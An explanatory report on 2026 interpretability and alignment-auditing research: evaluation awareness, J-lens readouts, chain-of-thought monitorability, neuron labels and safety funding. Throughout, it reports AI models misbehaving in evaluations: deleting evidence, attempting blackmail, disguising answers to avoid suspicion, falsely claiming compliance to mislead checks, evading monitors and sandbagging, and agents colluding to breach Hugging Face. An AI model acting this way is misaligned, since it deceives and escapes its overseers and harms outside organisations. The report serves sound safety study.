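| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made Sonnet write about tests less often. Suppressing most of them led to misbehaviour on 5 per cent of prompts or fewer, and suppressing several led to none. When the researchers instead changed ten randomly chosen features by the same amount, Sonnet never misbehaved, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misbehaviour. The peak of 8–9 per cent comes from the most effective of the 14 directions, so it probably overstates the typical effect. In the sabotage test, a few per cent means one or a few responses out of 50, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

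In one honeypot, Sonnet could delete evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. It normally refused. When the researchers suppressed one of the test directions, it deleted the files. Awareness of being tested may therefore have influenced the refusal, even though Sonnet hadn't mentioned a test. But Sonnet also deleted the files without writing anything about whether it should, which is unusual, and Anthropic acknowledges that suppressing the direction may just have made it reason less well.

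The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training. That version was more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic took this to mean that training had both improved Sonnet 4.5's behaviour and made it more aware of tests. It concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that it was still better behaved than Sonnet 4.

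Internal evidence clearly changed the conclusion here, because on behaviour alone Anthropic could have reported a perfect score on all three tests. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is less secure, because the researchers suppressed awareness of being tested only in the new model. If Sonnet 4 also recognised some of the tests, its true rate would have been higher than 11 per cent, which would strengthen Anthropic's case. The researchers would have to suppress its awareness too to find out.

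Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on later models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse. To explain this, Anthropic suggested either that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests indicated, or that it might use its suspicion of being tested as one way to recognise misuse, which would work in real life too. thezvi remarks that this should not be so hard to test.

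He also notes that suppressing the direction made the model write about tests less often but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness of them. This is a serious limitation, because if the model still recognises a test, its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do when it believes the situation is real.

### Reading awareness that models do not express

In 2026, Anthropic tried to directly measure Claude Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness of being tested. The researchers first removed any scenario that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then applied an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language, just before each of the model's replies. A language model sorted the descriptions by whether they indicated a test.

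In simulated conversations from Anthropic's audits, 83.0 per cent of Mythos Preview's turns showed no awareness of being tested, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 7.6 per cent showed awareness, which the model mostly didn't express. Unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7 per cent of conversations, a larger share because one aware turn is enough for a conversation to count.

As a control, the researchers applied the same tool to 465 records of real programming work inside Anthropic. It flagged awareness of a test in only seven of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3 per cent, so it does not flag such awareness indiscriminately. Anthropic cautions that the tool might raise more false alarms on real conversations with higher stakes, which are closer to the scenarios in its audits.

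The researchers also built a probe from the difference between prompts that mentioned a test and matching prompts that did not. Its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. At least one of the two methods is therefore partly measuring something else, so the figure of 7.6 per cent is best read as a rough estimate. Anthropic is more confident in the cases that both methods flagged. In one, a simulated credit union customer hinted at suicidal thoughts, and Mythos Preview gently offered crisis resources. The model wrote about the customer as a person in distress, but the verbaliser described the exchange as "an AI safety test scenario".

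Suppressing awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview again moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. The effect on deception was small, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did normally.

Researchers also used internal evidence to interpret particular incidents. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task, but it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No feature related to wrongdoing was active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model deliberately widened the margin of error on its submitted answer.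 The concealment was already visible in the model's written reasoning, where it wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence was more useful for judging the search, because the text alone could not easily rule out intent.

In another case, the model's written reasoning gave no warning. Its instructions ruled out macros (small programs) for a task, but it used them anyway and added a line to its file stating that it had not. It wrote nothing about anyone checking the work, but the verbaliser described the line as a trick to mislead automated checks. A person who compared the line with the rest of the file could have caught the false statement, but could only have guessed at its purpose. Anthropic did not test whether the model's apparent thoughts about a grader caused what it did, so the verbaliser's description is an interpretation of the activations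 and does not yet explain the behaviour.

The tools also failed in informative ways. When the model deleted a test file against instructions, the verbaliser's output repeatedly mentioned worries about grading, but the researchers found no matching feature in their sparse autoencoder, and they suspect its dictionary was too small. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" also didn't behave as its name suggests. In a case where the model had searched for login details, moderately strengthening the feature made the model refuse the task more often. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and its bad associations, and that the associations have the greater effect when the feature is strong enough. A developer who used such a feature as a simple control could get the opposite of the intended effect.

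Researchers had even less success in explaining where the misbehaviour came from. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions had become more common during the later stages of training, but the researchers could not clearly link this to changes in particular features. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for phrases and commands from the misbehaviour turned up examples that had rewarded something very similar. As with the planted objective, a simple search was a strong alternative to the internal tools.

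Later Claude models have become harder to test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that its activations indicate that it represents these actions as transgressive as it takes them. In Claude Sonnet 5, written mentions of tests became significantly more common, and Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. But if a model can mostly tell tests from real use, good test results are reassuring only to the extent that it behaves the same way in both.

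### OpenAI and the chain of thought

OpenAI's published case for GPT-6 Astra relies mainly on behavioural tests and on monitoring what the model writes and does, including its chain of thought. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a reader, usually another AI model, checks that text for signs of misbehaviour. This method can cover long tasks with little effort, whereas an attribution graph explains the choice of a single token. But it doesn't examine the network's internals, so it works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

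OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that chain-of-thought monitoring has become less reliable. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

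Forkast, a trade news site, reports that a measure of a model's control over its chain of thought rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. It links the loss of legibility to recurrent depth, a design that makes the model's internal traces harder to read. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention this design, so the explanation needs better support. If it is right, some of the reasoning that Sol wrote as text would now happen in Astra's activations, where only interpretability methods could read it.

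The decline should not be overstated, because Astra evaded the monitors mostly when OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be. But if the flags depended on reading the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra writing less there that would reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond examining the chain of thought.

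OpenAI's measure of test awareness has a related limitation. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to stress that the measure counts only what the model writes. It looks for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, and for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Most of the awareness Anthropic found in Mythos Preview was unspoken. If Astra is similar, the measure would miss most of its test awareness.

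OpenAI added in the same update that finding no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an online critique, leaves open the possibility that Astra is only pretending to share its developers' aims, and argues that Astra could pass many of the published tests even without pretending. This is a fair criticism of the tests, though weak tests don't show that Astra is misaligned. Better scores on more tests of the same kind can't settle the question, so reliable evidence from inside the model would be very valuable.

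In December 2025, according to Axios, Google DeepMind released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. These tools help outside researchers study models and check one another's results, whereas Anthropic's cards report what evidence from inside a model showed about it when the company was about to sell it.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could learn

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a serious fault that arose naturally, and the agents left a large written record. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents' written reasoning therefore did not alert OpenAI in time to stop the attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, later tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products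 at the time would have prevented the incident. This suggests that the failure was partly that OpenAI had not applied existing safeguards to internal work. OpenAI has since required monitoring of all Astra's tool use, which can alert staff who are able to stop it.

The text was much more useful after the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. A developer who thought the agents only wanted the answers might hide those and leave the scorer exposed.

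The outside investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, according to Axios. Their account of why one group of AI agents misbehaved therefore depends partly on other agents' analysis, which people could not fully check.

None of these findings comes from the agents' activations, and the written record doesn't show what caused the decisions. The agent that cited its peers may have been persuaded by their example, or it may have been going to attack anyway and written a justification. The findings also don't explain why about 500 agents did not take part.

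Researchers could test the influence of the peers' messages without interpretability by restarting an agent from the same point without those messages and seeing how often it still joined. They also wouldn't have needed internal evidence to show that this agent recognised a limit, because it had written that it did. Activations would be more useful for studying the agents that wrote no reason, or for checking whether those that declined represented the attack differently. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview suggests that such a comparison is feasible, but it would require access to the weights, which outside investigators seldom get.

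### Whether the checks keep pace

Anthropic's own ratings give some idea of how well the checks have worked. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, the company reported that it had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new properties of concern. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

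Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, puts the risk at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, kept the rating at low. Internal evidence had changed how Anthropic interpreted some test results, but the overall rating changed only in response to incidents in the outside world.

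Interpretability also plays a limited part in the company's overall safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that a severe, pervasive and undetected fault is very unlikely. These are experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Interpretability is not one of the four, although it contributes to the alignment assessment. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

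On 9 October, Anthropic described more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on data. Some incidents involved American government sites. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the earlier breaches and says they had minimal effect. Publishing such cases between releases lets outsiders compare the company's earlier assurances with a record of naturally occurring faults. That record would be more informative if Anthropic also stated whether its internal tools had given any warning of each fault.

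On the day Anthropic published the lower-confidence rating for Fable 5.1, Evan Hubinger said that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard". The evidence from the cards supports him. Models recognise more tests and don't always say so, and OpenAI reports that the text auditors have relied on is becoming less informative. Hubinger called for new techniques such as interpretability, which he hopes will help, but he did not claim that they are already good enough.

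Anthropic's 2027 deadline for reliably detecting most model problems is now very close. Its researchers have made progress, going in less than a year from suppressing a few chosen directions in Sonnet 4.5 to estimating how often Mythos Preview silently recognised a test. But nobody has published a detection rate for faults that arise naturally. In *AuditBench*, the nearest substitute, the best tools found little more than half of the planted behaviours with ten guesses each, and those tools did not use the model's internals. Anthropic therefore looks unlikely to reach its goal on time by interpretability alone. This forecast is uncertain because the benchmark dates from March 2026 and tests an older model, and both the investigating agents and the methods for reading activations have been changing quickly.

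## 2026: new reading methods and the dispute over readable neurons

Disappointment with feature dictionaries lowered researchers' confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 overview, recalls that by 2024 or 2025 "everyone was back to feeling confused and miserable", and that researchers gave up hoping for one technique that would do everything. It adds that the work had started to feel exciting again. Two publications raised hopes further. In July 2026, a group at Anthropic described a method that takes little compute to read words a model is disposed to say but has not said. In October, a researcher at the startup Goodfire argued that single neurons, which much of the field had stopped trying to read, had been readable all along.

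### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model could put into words if asked. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and built on an older method called the logit lens. At its last layer, a transformer multiplies its running list of numbers, *h*, by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token it might write next. The logit lens applies *W* to the list from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. The results make sense near the last layer but get worse in earlier layers, which use different directions to represent the same things.

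The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds a translation step. A Jacobian is a table of small effects. Here it records how much each number in the final list would change if someone slightly changed each number in the earlier list. The researchers calculated these effects for a change at position *t* in the text on that position and every later one, *t′*, and averaged them over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for all t′ ≥ t

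scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. On a single prompt, the effect of a change depends on what the model is doing at that point. Averaging across prompts removes most of this dependence and leaves a general tendency to say a word, now or later. The lens produces a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position. When the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in a range of layers.

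Each token also has its own direction in the activations, so the researchers could test whether the model uses what the lens finds. They gave Sonnet the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer 8, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations.

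Suppose the activations are three numbers, (3, 0.5, 2), and the directions for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The activations score 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant". The swap changes them to (0.5, 3, 2) and leaves whatever the third number represents unchanged. In a real model the directions are not perpendicular, so the researchers must first calculate how much of each direction the activations contain.

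After the swap, Sonnet answered 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, choosing a replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some "8", swapping the animals would change the answer directly, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

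The researchers also represented each middle step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied that step. They split this representation into a part that J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the first part. This is probably the paper's best evidence, because a small part of the representation had most of the effect on the answer.

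Many parts of the model appear to read the same representation. When researchers swapped the representation of "France" for that of "China", Sonnet gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about each separately. However, across 16 kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers by another route, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The weights are also consistent with many parts sharing a representation, since in the middle layers the next MLP amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

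The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory about how the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Replication and limits

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, contains responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. Neel Nanda, who works for a competitor, found the central claim persuasive. He and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, and reproduced several results in weaker form. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks may be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable.

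On multi-step questions in Qwen, swapping in the new answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the replication could not rule out the explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had excluded in Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" have similar directions, a model could find the capital without first working out the country.

The J-lens takes little compute. Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 prompts but found that ten work almost as well. Nanda's group built a rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips, using four prompts. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that building a transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights would take 3,800 hours on one H100. Nanda's group did not test its Qwen version thoroughly, and the J-lens produces a list of words, which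 contains much less information than an attribution graph. Even so, the compute required is unlikely to prevent researchers from using the J-lens on the largest models.

The method's omissions are a bigger problem. J-lens directions never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in activations. They were mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and the basic lens can name only concepts that have a single token. In an example from Nanda's commentary, Qwen's readout on ambiguous sentences contained single Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". He suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar representations, which the lens would miss because no single English token expresses them.

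A model can also use information without that information appearing in the lens. Claude can continue a passage with line breaks at a consistent width, which requires counting characters. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. This matters to auditors because repeated training makes a model's behaviour well practised.

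When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero at the heaviest setting. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests and on judging the sentiment of a text hardly changed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", a broader claim than these results support.

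### Use in audits

In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described progress it had invented instead. It didn't explain why in its answer, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as it read the search results. It had apparently taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions or false material in what a model reads. Nanda was impressed because he would not have thought of this explanation.

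Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to run a suppression experiment like the one Anthropic had run for Sonnet 4.5's system card. In a test that gave Sonnet an opportunity for blackmail, they removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

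Nanda is wary of this result because removing those directions may only stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, which would make it more likely to continue as if the scenario were real. He still expects some genuine effect, because Sonnet never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 original runs where it did not mention a test. At the later rate of 7 per cent, about four of those runs would have ended in blackmail.

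The researchers then tried to change what the lens reads. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but did not train its behaviour on the tasks themselves. On a test of whether the model admits that an earlier step faked a software bug, its dishonesty score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honest" became more prominent in the readout, and removing the directions for those words raised the score to 0.22. This is a promising way to improve behaviour, but it could weaken the lens as a check, because finding "honest" in a model's activations is less informative if developers trained the model to have it there.

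Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators then test by other means. He also expects many false positives and wants data on how often they occur.

### Descriptions in sentences

Other methods produce sentences instead of a list of words. The simplest inserts an activation into a prompt and asks the same model to say what it represents. Activation oracles, like the one that helped in *AuditBench*, learn from example questions to which the trainers know the right answer. A natural-language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used to find planted faults, needs no such examples. One network turns an activation vector *x* into text, and a second network sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector:

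x → description → x̂

Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖², which rewards descriptions that contain enough information to recover the original. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of a list of active features. Unlike the features, the paragraph needs no further labelling, and it can express relations that a single word cannot, such as that the model thinks the user is testing it.

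Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods require far more compute than the J-lens and can produce statements with no basis in the activations. Such statements are easy to believe because the text is fluent. A low reconstruction error supports the description as a whole but not each sentence in it. To check a sentence, a researcher can delete it and rebuild the vector from the remaining text. For example, if deleting the sentence about a test raises the error from 0.20 to 0.35, that sentence carries information about the activations. If deleting a remark about the user's age leaves the error at 0.20, the remark may well be invented.

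Because the two networks train together, they could pass this check with wordings that mean something to the second network and something else to a human reader. Researchers can test for this by paraphrasing the text. If the second network relies on the text's ordinary meaning, the paraphrase should rebuild the vector about as well. It also helps to run the tool on cases where the answer should be no, as Anthropic did when it applied its verbaliser to records of ordinary programming work.

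Even a description that passes these checks shows only what the activations contain. To find out whether that content affects the model's behaviour, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the result, for instance by rebuilding the vector from an edited description. Agreement between methods also helps, but less when the methods aren't independent. Nanda notes that the J-lens and natural-language autoencoders both rely on how a model's activations relate to words, so they might make the same mistakes. When Anthropic gave an auditing agent each tool in turn, the J-lens did moderately better than a sparse autoencoder and in some settings about as well as a natural-language autoencoder. However, Nanda was not sure that the reference answers used for scoring were correct, because he does not fully trust natural-language autoencoders.

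### The cat and car neuron again

All these tools read the running list of numbers passed between layers, where researchers don't expect any single number to mean much. Nick Cammarata thinks the field gave up on neurons too soon. He co-wrote the 2020 paper about the cat and car neuron and the 2023 paper on an attempt to label neurons with GPT-4. He is now at Goodfire and published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026.

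Cammarata starts from two explanations of why a neuron might respond to several things. Under superposition, the things are unrelated, so there is no common meaning to find. Under what he calls recursive generalisation, a neuron learns one thing and then extends to similar things, as a branch grows smaller branches. Those things do share a meaning, which researchers may have missed. Cammarata helped to propose both explanations, and in passages quoted by thezvi he says that he and the field bet on the wrong one.

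Cammarata's main example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. He had seen the same grid of images hundreds of times, but when he looked again and asked what one thing they might have in common, he almost immediately saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK, it responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata says the network has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose across different kinds of object.

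The pool table is better evidence for the V than the cats and cars are, since a neuron that only stored those two together would have no obvious reason to respond to it. But Olah and colleagues also found that the neuron fired for cats' legs, which fit a V less well. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from a news aggregator, reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. He had first written that it was not a cat and car neuron at all. Researchers could test the V directly, as Olah and colleagues did with curves, by showing the network V shapes without fur or headlights.

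Cammarata's examples from language models follow the same pattern. One neuron detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either sequence. Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses encoded in base64. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words there too.

He argues from this that if networks group similar things nearly everywhere, nothing in principle stops researchers from studying them neuron by neuron, and that modern models and AI tools make the work go well. Each explained neuron also limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword, so the task gets easier as more neurons are explained. He suggests, in a step he labels highly speculative, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term. He also claims that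 bigger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, which would mean that models get easier to explain as they grow, rather than harder.

The essay's evidence against superposition is weaker than its evidence for readable neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier online post, distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one hypothesis about how a network stores its features. Even if most neurons have a clear main meaning, the network could store further features as combinations of neurons. The list of numbers passed between layers needs to be considered separately. The J-lens alone gives it one direction per token, which is more directions than it has dimensions.

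Readable neurons would still change how researchers work, because they would remove what *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls a roadblock to tracing circuits from neuron to neuron.

### Ninety per cent of what

Cammarata's most quoted estimate, from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

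A pole is most likely one end of a neuron's range. A neuron in a model like Qwen can have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, and each end can respond to different things. Counting the ends separately makes a network look less polysemantic. If a neuron's positive end responds to legal language and its negative end to recipes, it has two clean poles, but a researcher counting whole neurons would call it polysemantic. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and these were spread at random, only about 81 per cent of neurons (0.9²) would have two clean poles.

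The second figure, for GPT-2 XL, comes from a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons. Cammarata judged that about 70 per cent of those sampled have just one main meaning. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but deciding what counts as one meaning adds much more uncertainty.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent from 2023. The 2023 figure counted neurons whose activations could be predicted from a short GPT-4 description with a score of at least 0.7. The new figures count neurons or poles that Cammarata, working with newer AI tools, judges to have one main meaning. A neuron that meets this standard can easily score below 0.7 on the 2023 test.

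Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on five tokens out of ten and not at all on the rest. Three of the five contain "iy", and the other two are part of "do it yourself". Predictions from a description that mentions only "iy" have a correlation of 0.65 with the activations, which is below the 2023 threshold. Someone who sees the second group as an offshoot of the first can still say the neuron has one main function.

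The Qwen figure is even harder to compare with the 2023 one, because it comes from a newer model and counts poles. The GPT-2 XL figures come from the same network, but the rise to 70 per cent reflects both better descriptions and a different standard. Scoring the new descriptions by the old method would show how much of the rise comes from each.

### From labels to mechanisms

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron illustrates his complaint. Each step from the letters to the phrase makes sense, but a long enough chain of such steps can connect almost anything.

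Cammarata answers that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. He adds that calling a neuron polysemantic often means the observer hasn't found a good explanation yet. The warning is fair, but it makes his own claim hard to refute, since someone might later find something in common among the parts of any mixture. He needs to show that a description found on one set of examples predicts both when the neuron responds to new ones and when it stays silent. The dobermann and snail examples begin to show the latter for 4e:55.

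Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were right. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups, so an auditor who has read every label could still miss a dangerous combination.

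Cammarata also thinks labels are not enough, and wants to study the neurons together with the data that flows between them. He sees "deception" as only a useful first frame, and thinks the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that matters for safety. He therefore expects that explaining the whole network may be easier than picking out the parts people care about. The weights rule out many combinations of labels, because they show which neurons can strongly affect which others. But a set of labels can be consistent and still wrong. The crossword comparison depends on checking each entry against its own clue, which in a network means changing a neuron and seeing whether the effect fits the label.

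The 2023 labels for year neurons failed such a check when Huang and colleagues ran it. Improved labels might do better, but someone has to test them. A complete list of neuron labels would also leave out the transformer's attention heads, which accounted for most of the behavior explained by Wang and colleagues' circuit.

Reactions depended partly on whether people worked in interpretability. One observer quoted by thezvi joked that half his feed was OpenAI staff outside the field treating the essay as the second coming, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, called it fine. Dean Ball of OpenAI was enthusiastic, but in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* he concedes that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the finding but wrong about what it means. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the more hopeful interpretation, because its business depends on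 interpretability being practical.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of language models preliminary, and he promised a technical companion paper. After the 30 October revision, HeadTopics reported that the findings remained unverified and had not been peer-reviewed. For the 90 per cent figure to be convincing, the companion paper would have to state how he sampled the poles, how often independent judges agreed on a "main job", and how well the labels predicted the effect of changing a neuron.

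## Money, people and computing power for safety and for capability

A common explanation for interpretability's slow progress is that companies and governments spend far more on making AI models capable than on making them safe. Almost nobody disputes that capability gets more money, but estimates of the gap vary enormously, partly because people use "safety" for three different amounts. The largest is the money for all AI safety, which includes policy work, defences against misuse and training for newcomers. Part of that money goes to technical safety research, which covers how to make models behave as intended and how to check that they do. Interpretability gets only part of the money for technical research, and funders seldom report it separately.

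### One donor, then governments

For years, most of the money for AI safety outside the companies came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Longterm Wiki, drawing on an analysis posted to the forum LessWrong, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, about 12 per cent of its total giving. However, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024 alone, which would be half of that eight-year total. The older analysis probably missed some later grants or used a narrower definition, so the early figures are rough.

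Governments began funding AI safety around 2023, and *A genealogy of AI safety*, an online history of the field, argues that their funding overtook philanthropy's at about that time. Canada, for example, gave its new AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme. National institutes also test models and advise ministers, so their budgets are a poor guide to spending on technical research. Philanthropy has grown fast in 2026 and may have regained the lead.

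### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and it planned to use automated interpretability as one of its methods. OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

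This was a much smaller promise than a fifth of OpenAI's computing power in later years. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023 and 1,000 by the end of the four years, the pledge would still be for 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total. People who spoke to the journalist Jeremy Kahn in May 2024 said OpenAI had also never made clear how it would spread the amount over the four years. It could have provided 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year.

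Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20 per cent. Leike's public complaint supports their account, but without a figure from OpenAI, outsiders can't say how large the shortfall was. Before it broke up, the team produced some interpretability research, including the dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

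OpenAI's non-profit parent gave little to outside safety research in the same period. It paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

### The call for one third

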